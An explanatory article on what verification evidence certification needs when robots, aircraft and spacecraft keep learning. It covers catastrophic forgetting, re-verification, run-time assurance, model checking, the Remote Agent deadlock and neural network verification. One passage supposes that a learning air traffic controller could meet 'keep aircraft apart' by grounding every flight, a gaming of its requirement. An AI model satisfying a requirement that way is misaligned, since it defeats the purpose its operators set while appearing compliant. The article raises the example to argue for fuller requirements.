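# Certifying robots and spacecraft that keep learning: what verification evidence is needed

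## What changes when a certified machine keeps learning?

Certification is a finding by an authority or independent body that a system meets stated requirements, based on evidence such as test reports, analyses and sometimes mathematical proofs. The process was developed for designs that stay fixed after approval. Some robots, aircraft and spacecraft now run software that changes its own behaviour with experience, or that the maker replaces every few weeks. The machine in service may then differ from the one that was certified, and the original evidence may no longer apply to it.

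### The vocabulary of approval

A regulator is the public body that oversees safety in a field, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in US civil aviation. Its rules are called regulations. Standards, usually written by expert panels, explain how a maker can show compliance with those rules. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, stress that certification is a legal assessment, not a scientific one. A certificate means that the law treats the system as "safe enough" and the remaining risk as acceptable, as Fisher, Collins and colleagues (2018) put it in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, but it does not guarantee safety. In aviation, the usual ceiling for a catastrophic failure is about one in a billion per flight hour, which is hard to establish over any system's lifetime.

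Verification shows that a system meets its requirements, while validation confirms that it does its intended job in its real surroundings. A robot can pass verification and fail validation if its requirements are wrong. Formal verification is mathematical proof, usually done by computer, that a model of a system satisfies a precisely stated property. In its most popular form, model checking, a program explores every possible execution of the model, whereas testing only samples them. But the proof applies only to the model, and nobody can describe the physical world exactly in finite terms. Engineers therefore work with an abstraction that is probably wrong somewhere, and they need other evidence that the machine matches the model.

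A safety case combines this material into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems* (Rushby, 2009) contrasts this approach with certification against a standard such as DO-178B, the long-established guidance for airborne software. Standards work well in conservative fields, where they record lessons from earlier systems, but they seem likely to work less well where new designs appear faster than people can gain experience with them.

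### How evidence attaches to one version

Verification evidence can be closely tied to a robot's design. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes an illustrative small wheeled robot that patrols four points in a nuclear storage facility, in a set order, and measures radiation at each. A supervising controller has three modes. In Patrol, the robot drives normally. If the dose rate exceeds a threshold R1, the controller switches to Caution and the robot slows down. Above a higher threshold, R2, it switches to Emergency Retrieval, and the robot stops and waits for someone to fetch it. A low battery ends the mission in any mode. The researchers used one model checker to examine whether this logic behaves correctly and another, PRISM, to calculate the probabilities of different mission outcomes.

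A proof that "whenever the dose rate exceeds R2, the robot stops and stays stopped" applies to a model with those three modes, those switches and those two thresholds. If the maker adds a fourth mode, in which the robot backs out of the hot area instead of halting, the proof is still correct for the old model but does not cover the new one. Somebody must then re-verify the property, which means renewing the evidence for it after the system has changed. Abeywickrama and colleagues built a tool that regenerates the matching part of the safety case whenever the PRISM properties or results change. They also propose a procedure for later modifications, in which engineers classify each claim as valid, invalid or uncertain and then plan new evidence for those not judged valid.

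For an ordinary machine this is laborious but workable, because changes are rare, come from the maker and have version numbers. Civil aviation rules assume that changes will follow this pattern. In *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues (2015) trace current certification processes to the idea that engineers must completely specify and verify correct behaviour before operation. Fisher and colleagues find a similar assumption that hazards are finite in number, that the developer can identify them all beforehand, and that the list stays the same for the life of the system. A module that learns in service undermines these assumptions, because the developer, already unsure what the surroundings will be like, is now also unsure what the machine will do in them.

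### Four kinds of change

*Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016) defines an adaptive system as one that changes its behaviour through an active feedback process when the system or its environment changes. That definition covers both a controller that adjusts a single number and a network that rewrites millions of them. For certification, it is more useful to ask what changes, how often, and who could check the change before it takes effect. The inspection robot, with a few invented additions, can illustrate all four cases.

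**A controller tunes its gains.** If a robot drifts ten centimetres off its line, the controller multiplies that error by a number called the gain to get a steering correction. An adaptive controller revises the gain as tyres wear or the load shifts, perhaps many times a second. Only a handful of numbers change, and the form of the controller stays the same. No person can approve each value before the motors respond to it, so engineers have to examine the adjustment rule in advance and show that it cannot make the robot unstable. Aircraft use a more restricted version called gain scheduling, in which the computer looks up gains in a table according to the flight condition, and engineers can inspect every entry. *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (Jacklin, 2008) reported that controllers that learn in flight had not been deployed commercially, and attributed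 this to certification.

**A planner chooses among prepared configurations.** The robot's three modes are an example. The robot switches modes whenever a reading crosses a threshold, but this doesn't change its design, because the designers wrote every mode in advance. The maker and the regulator can therefore check each mode, and each switch between modes, before the robot first moves. The number of configurations limits this approach, since ten independent two-way settings already give 1,024.

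**A neural network updates its weights on board.** A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units that multiply, add and pass on numbers. The multipliers are its parameters, usually called weights, and training adjusts them until the network gives the right outputs. In a learning robot, the network is often the policy, the rule that turns what the robot senses into what it does next. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm tries actions, scores the results with a reward and adjusts the weights to increase that reward. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) defines the aim as finding the policy π that maximises the expected value of Σ g(sₜ) over the steps of an attempt, where g(sₜ) is 1 if the state at step t meets the goal and 0 otherwise.

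If the inspection robot went on training like this during its patrols, which is called in-service learning, its parameters could change every evening, or every few seconds. No engineer would see the new values before the robot drove with them, so any check would have to run on the robot itself. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes this "learning AI" from "learned AI", which does not change in operation, because nobody can qualify each version of a system that keeps changing.

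**A maker retrains a model on fleet data and uploads it.** The robots only record data, and the maker does the training at its own premises. Between uploads, every robot runs a frozen model, one that does not change in service. An upload may alter every parameter at once, but it happens at a known moment, and the maker's engineers and the regulator can hold it back until they are satisfied. The difficulty is certifying updates quickly enough. The FAA expects safety assurance for each new version and accepts that this work limits how often a maker can issue one. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) describes the same problem in defence, where a system that needs certification from scratch after every patch cannot keep up with weekly updates.

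### Learning can remove what the tests found

A neural network can lose an old skill when it trains on a new task, because the training changes the same parameters that hold the old skill. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

Zhu and colleagues measured how much physical robot arms forget old tasks as they learn new ones. They used a vision-language-action model, a large network that converts camera images and a written instruction into arm movements, and scored each task from 0 to 100 with credit for partial completion. Training a separate model for each of five single-arm tasks gave an average score of 86.9. When they trained one model on the five tasks in sequence, its final average was 31.4. It scored 85 on the last task it learned and 0 on the second. Its scores on the four earlier tasks had fallen by an average of 81 points since it first learned them. Training on a sequence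 of two-arm tasks went almost as badly, with a final average of 38.3.

Mixing stored examples from earlier tasks into the training, a method called experience replay, raises the final average to 97.2 on both sequences. Keeping 2% of the old demonstrations prevented nearly all the loss, but with 0.2% the model still dropped about nine points. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports the same pattern in simulation. On one set of tasks, two large models lost roughly 70 and 75 percentage points of success on earlier tasks without replay, and almost nothing with it.

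The failures matter more to a regulator than the remedy does. They occurred without an attack or a broken component. Each round of training made the arm better at its newest job, but an accurate test report on the second task would have been useless three tasks later. Replay makes such losses rare for skills that were stored and retested, but it proves nothing about the others, and an emergency response that hardly ever occurs in the data could easily be overlooked. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) likewise concludes that replay and competing methods often reduce forgetting but carry no formal guarantee, so re-validation is still needed.

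### The gap between version 1 and version 2

Version 1 has parameters θ, and an update u gives version 2 the parameters θ′ = θ + u. A proof or a test campaign has established that version 1 has a property φ, such as stopping above R2. That result alone implies nothing about version 2, even if u is small, because a slight shift in the weights can change the output wherever two actions were nearly tied. Extending the result to version 2 requires a further premise that connects the two versions.

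Evidence can be authentic and unexpired and still not apply to a system that has changed since it was evaluated. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an evaluation of version 17 of an agent's software, which may no longer apply once the agent becomes version 18. The evaluation still applies if its declared scope covered that kind of adaptation from the start. Whether evidence remains applicable therefore depends largely on whether it originally covered one set of parameters or a whole class of them.

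Repeating the entire evaluation after every update would close the gap, but Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note that this is often impractical because of the computation required, the delay, and training data that is no longer accessible. It would also be unnecessary for some updates. Fisher and colleagues observe that some changes call for a recall and a new certificate, while others don't affect safety and the machine could keep operating. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) relate this difference to the boundaries between components. If an updated component still meets its contract with neighbouring components (the stated assumptions about its inputs and promises about its outputs), local checks may be enough. If the update changes the boundary itself, several downstream claims may no longer hold. They say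 that principled rules for telling these situations apart still need research.

### Three links between old evidence and a new version

Engineers can supply the missing premise by checking the new version, by bounding the change, or by making safety independent of the learner.

Checking the new version means running the proof or the tests again on θ′. This places no restriction on what the machine may learn, and it suits fleet retraining, which has a natural pause before the upload. On-board learning is a poor fit because the robot would need a verification program that finishes before the next update arrives. Engineers can reduce the work by renewing only the evidence that the change affects, but then they must know which evidence that is.

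Bounding the permitted changes moves the verification work to before further learning begins. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compute a certified parameter region T around θ, in which every θ′ keeps the expected error on an earlier task at or below a limit δ. If training proposes values outside T, the method moves them back inside. The original proof of that property therefore still covers version 2. The robot's three prepared modes are the simplest example, a region with three members, and fixed upper and lower limits on a gain are another. A region containing only θ also meets the definition but forbids all learning, so a useful region must be large, including in the directions that the next task requires. The guarantee doesn't cover performance on the new task. The method's published trials include image classification and hate-speech detection, which differ considerably from controlling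 a moving machine.

Making safety independent of the learner means designing the system so that its safety proof does not depend on θ. For example, a learning network could steer the inspection robot while a separate, fixed controller reads the dose rate and cuts the motors above R2. The evidence would then concern only a sensor, a few lines of logic and a brake, however the network's parameters change. Rushby's *Certification for Adaptive Controls* describes the general form, Lui Sha's Simplex architecture, in which an untrusted controller operates inside an envelope and a certified controller takes over when the system reaches the edge. Zheng and colleagues make this arrangement, known as run-time assurance, a central part of their plan for vehicles and drones that use large AI models.

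This protection extends only to what the fixed part can sense and prevent. A radiation cut-off does not help if the network forgets the third patrol point or starts steering the robot too close to people. The fallback must also make the situation safe. Halting can do that for a robot on the floor of a storage facility, but not for an aircraft in flight. Rushby considers a damaged aircraft whose adaptive controller needs freedom to go beyond the normal envelope. A pilot or an automatic switch would then have to remove the guardrail. He thinks no one could certify an automatic switch and pilots would never use a manual one.

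## What can be proved about a robot's decisions before deployment?

To carry evidence from one version of a machine to the next, someone must first establish a property of the first version. When a robot makes discrete choices, such as whether to drive on or stop, engineers can sometimes prove that property mathematically. The two main methods are model checking and theorem proving.

### Checking every run of a small rule

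A simplified controller for the inspection robot has three modes: Patrol, Caution and Stop. The dose reading is low (up to R1), medium (above R1 but not above R2) or high (above R2). A mode paired with a reading makes a state, so there are nine states. Suppose an engineer writes the following rule, which the controller applies once per step:

- In Patrol, switch to Caution if the dose is above R1.
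- In Caution, switch to Stop if the dose is above R2, or back to Patrol if it is low.
- In Stop, stay in Stop.

Nobody knows where the radiation is, so the model allows the dose to take any of its three values after each step. Each state therefore has three possible successors.

The engineer also has to write the requirement in a form that a computer can check. Temporal logic adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. The symbol □ means "at every step from now on", and ◇ means "now or at some later step". The requirement that a high dose always leads to a stop becomes □(high → ◇Stop).

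A model checker starts from Patrol with a low dose, lists the successors of that state, then their successors, and continues until no new states appear. It searches the resulting map for a run that breaks the requirement, and here it finds one:

1. The robot is in Patrol and the dose is low.
2. It drives onto a small hot spot. The mode is still Patrol and the dose is high.
3. The rule switches the mode to Caution, but the robot has already passed the hot spot and the dose is low again.
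4. The rule switches the mode back to Patrol, which returns the robot to the first state.

The robot can repeat this loop forever and never stop. The engineer can use this run, called a counterexample, to locate the fault. A tester would find the same fault only by trying a reading that jumps from low to high and back within a step. The engineer fixes the fault by adding a new first line that switches the robot to Stop from any mode if the dose is above R2. When the checker runs again, all three states with a high dose lead to Stop and no transition leaves Stop, so the requirement holds for every run of the model.

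Nine states are easy to search, but each added detail multiplies the number. Adding a battery with 100 levels and a floor of 50 by 50 squares would raise it to 2.25 million. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2022) describes an inspection rover with a route planner that a model checker could not handle on any grid larger than four by four squares.

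### Proving the same rule as a theorem

Theorem proving replaces the search with an argument that covers all cases at once. A person writes the argument, and a trusted program called a proof assistant checks each step. For the repaired rule, let mₙ be the mode and dₙ the dose at step n. Let H(n) be the claim that if dₖ exceeded R2 at some step k before n, then mₙ is Stop.

At step 0 there is no earlier step, so H(0) holds. Suppose that H(n) holds and that the dose exceeded R2 at some step before n + 1. If this happened before step n, the robot is already in Stop, and the rule keeps it there. If it happened at step n, the new first line switches the robot to Stop. Either way H(n + 1) holds, so by induction the claim holds at every step. The proof works for any value of R2 and does not limit the number of steps or dose values.

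With the original rule, the proof fails when the robot is in Patrol at step n, because the rule then selects Caution. A person has to notice this, since a proof assistant doesn't produce a counterexample. Fisher and colleagues describe theorem proving as the formal method that demands the most expertise. They also note that it has an advantage for machines that change, because engineers can replay an old proof on the next version of a system and, in some settings, have to help the proof assistant only with the steps that the change has broken.

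The inspection rover team used theorem proving to verify the planner's requirements for a grid of any size. To do so, they had to replace their detailed model of the planner with a more abstract one, which may have reduced its accuracy.

### Which decisions suit which proof

A real robot makes many kinds of decision, and few are as simple as a choice among three modes. The certification framework of Fisher, Mascardi, Rozier, Schlingloff, Winikoff and Yorke-Smith therefore divides an autonomous system into three layers. The Reactions layer contains the fast feedback loops that keep a machine stable, including adaptive control. The Rules layer applies explicit instructions for normal situations. The Principles layer takes over when no rule fits or when following a rule would do harm. Their example is a drone about to crash that must choose between breaching a geofence (a boundary it is forbidden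 to cross) over empty land and coming down among people.

| Layer | Aviation example | Model checking | Theorem proving | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Autopilot | Possible with coarse models, or with methods that handle differential equations | Has established the stability of control systems | Common |
| Rules | Rules of the air | In wide use | In wide use | Common |
| Principles | Airmanship | Some work on high-level and ethical decisions | Rare | No proposals known to Fisher and colleagues |

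The division helps with certification because it separates explicit decisions from continuous control. A vacuum cleaner needs almost nothing in the Principles layer, whereas a home-care robot needs all three layers.

All of this depends on a precise requirement, and Fisher and colleagues ask regulators to supply much of it. Existing standards are written for people, who fill the gaps with common sense. A pilot knows that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts and would notice if a wing came off, so no rule mentions either. Software needs explicit instructions, so the framework asks regulators to state which rules a system must obey, what overall behaviour they expect and which outcomes would be bad, including the ones that seem too obvious to mention.

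Regulators should also state how busy the system will be. An automated air traffic controller could satisfy "keep aircraft apart" by grounding every flight. A requirement to grant take-off requests within a set time rules out that solution and would also stop a learning system from discovering it. The framework suggests drawing further requirements from the licences that people need for the same job. Engineers can identify what a pilot's examination tests, what it assumes and when a good pilot may break a rule, then decide how to assess each in software.

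### What an agent chooses, given what it believes

Decisions in the upper two layers are easier to verify if the program represents its reasons explicitly. A rational agent does this with beliefs, goals and intentions. A belief is an entry in memory, such as "the dose is high", and usually comes from the sensor software. An investigator can use these entries to tell whether a car sped because it had the wrong speed limit in memory or because it was trying to avoid a crash.

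Model checkers for such agents work on the program itself. AJPF, a tool for agents that run in Java, explores the possible executions of the agent's code and checks them against requirements that combine temporal logic with beliefs, goals and actions. For the inspection robot, an engineer could write □(B high → ¬A drive), where B marks a belief and A an action. This means that whenever the robot believes the dose is high, it does not choose to drive. To cover every situation, the engineer can let each incoming belief be true or false at every step.

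The requirement mentions belief because engineers cannot prove that the robot never drives through a hot area. That proof would need an exact model of the radiation, the detector and the floor, which nobody can write. The agent's choices depend only on its code and its beliefs, which engineers can examine exhaustively. A proof about those choices still holds when a belief is false, so if the detector fails and reports zero, the robot can drive into the radiation and still meet the requirement.

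*Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, a 2018 survey, lists agents of this kind that controlled a pilotless aircraft and cars driving in a platoon. The platoon researchers used a separate tool, UPPAAL, to check timing.

Such a proof can form part of a larger body of evidence, as in work on a planetary rover. Messages take between 4 and 24 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so a rover that made its own decisions could work much faster. In *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover*, Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues (2020) put a rational agent in charge of a simulated version of NASA's Curiosity. The rover visits three waypoints, A, B and C, in turn. It should skip any waypoint with high radiation and keep its arm and mast closed in strong wind.

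They used AJPF to prove, among other things, □(A move_to_waypoint(A) → ◇B at(A)): if the agent sets out for waypoint A, it will eventually believe that it has arrived. AJPF cannot handle a general "for any waypoint", so they wrote the formula out three times. Whether the wheels actually reach the waypoint is a separate matter, and so is the accuracy of the information on which the agent acts. For those parts of the system they chose other methods:

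- With Dafny, a tool that turns annotated programs into theorems, they verified a model of how the agent interprets its surroundings. It selects no action until the wheels, arm and mast are ready, and it is never at waypoint B while the radiation there is too high.
- With a model checker for message passing, they showed that when the arm's control software receives a task, it eventually returns a result.
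- With run-time monitors, they checked during the simulation that wind and radiation readings matched what the Dafny model assumed.

The study covers a known map, assumes that the battery never runs low, and uses an agent that does not learn. Cardoso and colleagues also did not combine the separate results into one argument, which they left to future work. That step matters because a proof about the agent and a proof about its messages do not automatically amount to a proof about the rover.

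### Keeping a proof when another part learns

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a way of joining such results. Engineers prove that one component behaves correctly provided that its surroundings meet a stated assumption. They then show separately that the surroundings do meet it. If M₁ is the first component, M₂ the rest of the system, A the assumption and P the safety property, the rule is:

1. M₁ satisfies P in any system that satisfies A.
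2. M₂ satisfies A.
3. Therefore M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P.

The rule matters for learning systems because the first step does not depend on how M₂ works. If M₂ contains a neural network and the maker retrains it, the first step remains valid and only the second needs new evidence.

Luckcuck and colleagues apply this idea to robots that run on the Robot Operating System, a common framework in which separate programs called nodes exchange messages. They write a contract for each node, with an assumption and a guarantee, and derive properties of the whole robot from the contracts. Each node can then have its own kind of evidence. The researchers expect engineers to test learned nodes and verify a planner mathematically. However, if a learned node has only been tested, any conclusion that depends on its contract also depends on those tests.

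In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues at NASA, Carnegie Mellon University and Boeing study an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centre line of a taxiway. A 24-layer neural network called TaxiNet estimates from each image how far the aircraft is from the line and the angle between its heading and the line. A conventional controller uses these estimates to steer the aircraft straight, left or right. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

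Păsăreanu and colleagues left the network and camera out of the proof. They divided position into three bands (left, centre and right) and heading into three, which gives nine possible estimates. With perfect estimates, the model checker found no errors in the controller. They then allowed the estimates to be arbitrarily wrong and had a program work backwards from every unsafe state to find which estimates lead there. The result is the weakest assumption, the least demanding condition on the network that still guarantees safety in this system. Any network that breaks it can lead to a violation.

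Suppose the aircraft is in the right-hand band, between 2.7 and 8 metres from the line, and pointing more than 11.66 degrees to the right. Only a left turn will keep it on the taxiway. The controller turns left for three of the nine estimates: "right band, pointing right", "right band, straight" and "centre, pointing right". The assumption therefore requires the network to give one of these three. The second is wrong about heading and the third about position, but both are still safe. If the network reports "centre, straight", the controller drives straight on and the model aircraft leaves the taxiway.

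The method remains practical for more detailed models. The coarse model of the controller and aircraft has 99 states, and the assumption over the network's estimates has 7. With 303 possible estimates, the model grows to 92,709 states and the assumption to 301, and computing the assumption took about 82 seconds on a laptop. The number of parameters in the network doesn't affect the analysis, which doesn't use the network's internals.

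The argument fails at the second step of the rule. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that TaxiNet meets the assumption, because the network is too complex and nobody can write down every image that a camera might take. Measurements suggest that TaxiNet would not meet it anyway. Păsăreanu's *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* gives the network's average errors as 1.185 metres and 7.86 degrees, which look small beside limits of 8 metres and 35 degrees. But the team also estimated from 11,108 images that when the aircraft was in the right-hand band, the network placed it in the centre 39.8% of the time. When the aircraft was pointing right, the network reported "straight" 37.7% of the time and "left" 10.7%. If the two errors are independent, as the team's model assumes, about 26% of readings in the position described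 above would produce an unsafe command.

A run-time monitor can still check the assumption and abort the operation if the network's outputs violate it. In the team's analysis, this kept the aircraft safe, but the probability that the network would violate the assumption approached 1 as the run grew longer. A more accurate network took longer to violate it.

Retraining could raise or lower these figures. A new network might have a smaller average error but do worse in the one position where only a left turn is safe, so a better overall score doesn't show that the proof still applies. The evidence has to address the assumption itself. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest testing and even training the network against it, which would permit harmless errors and penalise dangerous ones. If the controller learns, or if wear changes how the aircraft responds to steering, M₁ changes and engineers have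 to prove the first step again.

### A fault that came back in flight

The Remote Agent was an unusually direct test of model checking. This AI program planned activities, carried them out and diagnosed faults on Deep Space 1, a NASA probe launched in October 1998. In the spring of 1997, while the program was still in development, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center used model checking to analyze part of its executive, the component that carries out plans. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues report the findings in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*.

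Tasks in the executive can lock a condition they need, such as a camera being on. A background process called the daemon compares the locks with the spacecraft's actual state. If a locked condition fails, the tasks that depend on it have to end. The researchers wrote this requirement as □(property_broken → ◇tasks_informed), meaning that whenever a locked condition fails, the tasks are eventually informed. They also required every task to release its locks before finishing.

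Translating about 3,000 lines of Lisp code by hand into a 500-line model took about 12 person-weeks. Verification took another week, with each search lasting between half a second and 20 seconds. The verification revealed five errors. Three violated the first requirement, one violated the second, and one merely made the program do some work twice. The programmers said testing would probably have missed them.

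One of the counterexamples involves a very short interval:

1. The daemon compares the locks with the state of the spacecraft and finds no problem.
2. It checks a counter, sees that nothing new has happened and prepares to sleep.
3. Just before it sleeps, a locked condition fails and the counter goes up.
4. The daemon goes to sleep anyway, so the tasks never learn of the failure.

The researchers recommended making the check and the decision to sleep a single operation that nothing could interrupt.

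The Remote Agent took control of the probe on 17 May 1999. The next morning it failed to end a period of engine thrust. Two processes in the executive were each waiting for a signal from the other because an event had arrived between a check and a wait. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that this had not happened in thousands of runs on the ground. The first verification had identified this kind of fault, but the faulty code was in a different part of the executive, and the programmers had written it after that verification ended.

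The Ames group then tried to find the fault without knowing where it was. Some of them picked out about 700 suspicious lines, and others built a model from them. By Sunday, two days after they received the code, the model checker had found the same deadlock. Its similarity to the 1997 error had helped them narrow the search.

Repairing the fault would have meant validating the changed software, a problem that adaptive systems also face. The mission team had a patch but decided not to send it, because they hadn't tested it enough and thought the fault unlikely to recur. They flew a shorter, six-hour scenario with the old code and met the remaining 30% of the experiment's objectives. Before the flight, a review board had rejected 18 of 66 proposed changes to the software, including 6 of the last 10, because there was no longer time to revalidate the whole system after each one.

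### When the model or the requirement is wrong

A proof shows that a model meets a written requirement, but either the model or the requirement can be wrong. Fisher and colleagues make this point when they describe model checking as "garbage-in, garbage-out". The philosopher James Fetzer raised a version of this objection in "Program Verification: The Very Idea" (1988), arguing that mathematicians can prove things about abstract programs but not about the physical machines that run them. Roboticists still cite the article, for example in *Safe-ROS* (2025), which describes an architecture for robots in safety-critical work.

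The objection is correct, but it matters more for certification than for debugging. A counterexample from an imperfect model is still useful because engineers can compare it with the real code. Every error that the Ames group found in its model of the Remote Agent was also an error in the Lisp program. Certification depends on finding no errors, and that result is less reliable because an imperfect model can hide faults. The group had simplified the program informally and accepted that this might have hidden some.

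Engineers can narrow the gap between model and program in three ways. One is to check the code itself, as AJPF does, although this can be slow. Another is to automate the simplification. After the flight, the Ames group built a tool that replaced an ever-growing counter in the model with true-or-false facts, such as whether two counters were equal, and used a logic solver to ensure the simplified program still covered everything the original could do. A third is to generate the working software from the verified model. None of these methods checks the assumptions about sensors, motors and surroundings, which still need tests and monitoring.

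Wrong requirements are harder to deal with, because a computer can only check them against other requirements. It can show that two of them conflict before anyone builds the system, but it can't detect that one is missing. Luckcuck and colleagues warn that people still have to validate contracts against what the system is supposed to do. The licensing method in the certification framework is a reasonable way to search for omissions, though its designers say that it needs more development and that unusual situations remain especially hard to anticipate. Writing a requirement formally can make an omission easier to see. A regulator who reads "if the robot believes that the dose is high, it does not drive" can see at once that the requirement doesn't cover false beliefs.

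If a machine changes, a model that was accurate at first can also become wrong. In their 2018 work on self-certification, Fisher and colleagues propose that the robot store a description of its components and of the limits within which it was certified, and compare both with its actual condition. If a sensor is supposed to report 20 times a second but reports only 10 times, the robot can conclude that the sensor has failed, ignore it and alert an operator. They acknowledge that faults are harder to detect when data arrive on time but are incorrect. A network that has learned to misinterpret its camera images would produce this kind of fault.

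## What must be verified again after a neural network changes?

The taxiing study in the previous section left its network out of the proof because the network was too complex and took camera images as input. For a smaller network that takes only a few measured quantities as input, a program can often prove a property of the network itself for every input in a range. Retraining changes the weights that the proof relies on, so the engineers have to prove the property again. The work depends on the proof method and on how much of the old proof they can reuse.

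### Carrying bounds through the layers

Most networks arrange their units in layers. After multiplying and adding, each unit applies a simple function to the result. The most common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(x) = max(0, x).

Suppose that the inspection robot sets its speed near people with a network of two such units:

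v = ReLU(w·d) − ReLU(d − 0.1)

Here d is the scaled distance to the nearest person, v is the speed and w is a weight that training adjusts. The speed must not exceed 0.5 when d is between 0 and 0.2. Bound propagation covers every distance in that range with one calculation. For w = 2, it works as follows:

1. Bound the input: d lies between 0 and 0.2.
2. Carry the bounds through each unit. The value 2d lies between 0 and 0.4, and the first ReLU leaves it unchanged. The value d − 0.1 lies between −0.1 and 0.1, so the second ReLU gives between 0 and 0.1.
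3. Combine the units. The highest possible speed is the first unit's maximum minus the second unit's minimum, or 0.4 − 0 = 0.4.
4. Compare the result with the requirement. Since 0.4 is below 0.5, the robot obeys the limit at every distance in the range.

The bound is valid but loose because interval arithmetic doesn't account for both units receiving the same d. The first unit reaches 0.4 only when d is 0.2, and at that distance the second unit subtracts 0.1, so the true maximum is 0.3.

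If retraining raises w, the looseness starts to matter:

| w | Interval bound on v | True maximum of v | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | The proof succeeds |
| 2.6 | 0.52 | 0.42 | The proof fails, although the robot obeys the limit |
| 3.2 | 0.64 | 0.54 | The proof fails, and the robot breaks the limit |

In the last two rows, the calculated bound is above 0.5. An engineer who sees only that bound cannot tell whether the network is unsafe or the method is too coarse. Modern tools reduce this problem by replacing intervals with shapes that record some relations between units, but these are usually still approximations.

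### Searching every case

A verifier can settle the case of w = 2.6 by splitting it. The first unit's input is never negative in this range, so its ReLU has no effect. The second unit switches on at d = 0.1, which leaves two cases:

- If d is at most 0.1, the second unit gives 0. The speed is 2.6d, which is at most 0.26.
- If d is at least 0.1, the speed is 2.6d − (d − 0.1) = 1.6d + 0.1, which is at most 0.42.

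Within each case the network is a linear formula, so the bound is exact. Both results are below 0.5, which completes the proof. For w = 3.2, the second formula becomes 2.2d + 0.1, and d = 0.2 is a counterexample because the formula gives 0.54 there.

This method is called branch and bound, because the verifier calculates a bound first and splits the problem only where the bound is inconclusive. It is complete, meaning that with enough time it either proves the property or finds a counterexample, but this can take very long. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) notes that splitting all n ReLUs takes 2ⁿ bound calculations. *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (Tran and Xiang, 2020) reports that checking even simple properties is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

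Most searches end much sooner, because the bounds show that many units stay on one side of zero throughout the input range. But the running time is hard to predict from one version to the next, and retraining can make a true property harder to prove. When w rose from 2 to 2.6, the robot still obeyed its limit, but the proof needed three calculations instead of one.

### From ACAS Xu to larger networks

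Much of this research began with ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs in six layers. Each network takes five inputs describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and scores five possible turn advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Checking every combination of active and inactive ReLUs in one network would require about 10⁹⁰ cases.

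In 2017, Katz, Barrett, Dill, Julian and Kochenderfer wrote ten properties for these networks and checked them with a solver called Reluplex. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that the original checks took between seconds and days, and that some never finished. The 2026 competition included the same properties. Four of them apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, which makes 186 checks. Three tools settled all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per check, and the overall winner often needed only about two seconds. The results were 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples, so a benchmark can be "solved" even when many of its networks violate their requirements.

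Neural network verification is growing quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists eight teams and 25 benchmarks. The next year's competition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks, with 3,618 checks on 553 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound, and it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 checks in the main track. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which two developers created in two months with an AI coding agent, settled 3,108.

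The winner's results on seven benchmarks show how uneven this progress is:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Stability of a small drone's controller | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Object recognition under camera movement | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
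| Small vision transformers | up to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifiers trained for robustness | not listed | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner proved every property of a network with 138 million parameters but failed on more than a third of the properties for transformers with fewer than 76,000. Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, contain functions that are harder to bound than a ReLU. A wider input range also makes verification harder because it leaves more units undecided. Ladner and colleagues describe no benchmark with a vision-language-action model, the kind of network that controlled the robot arms in the first section.

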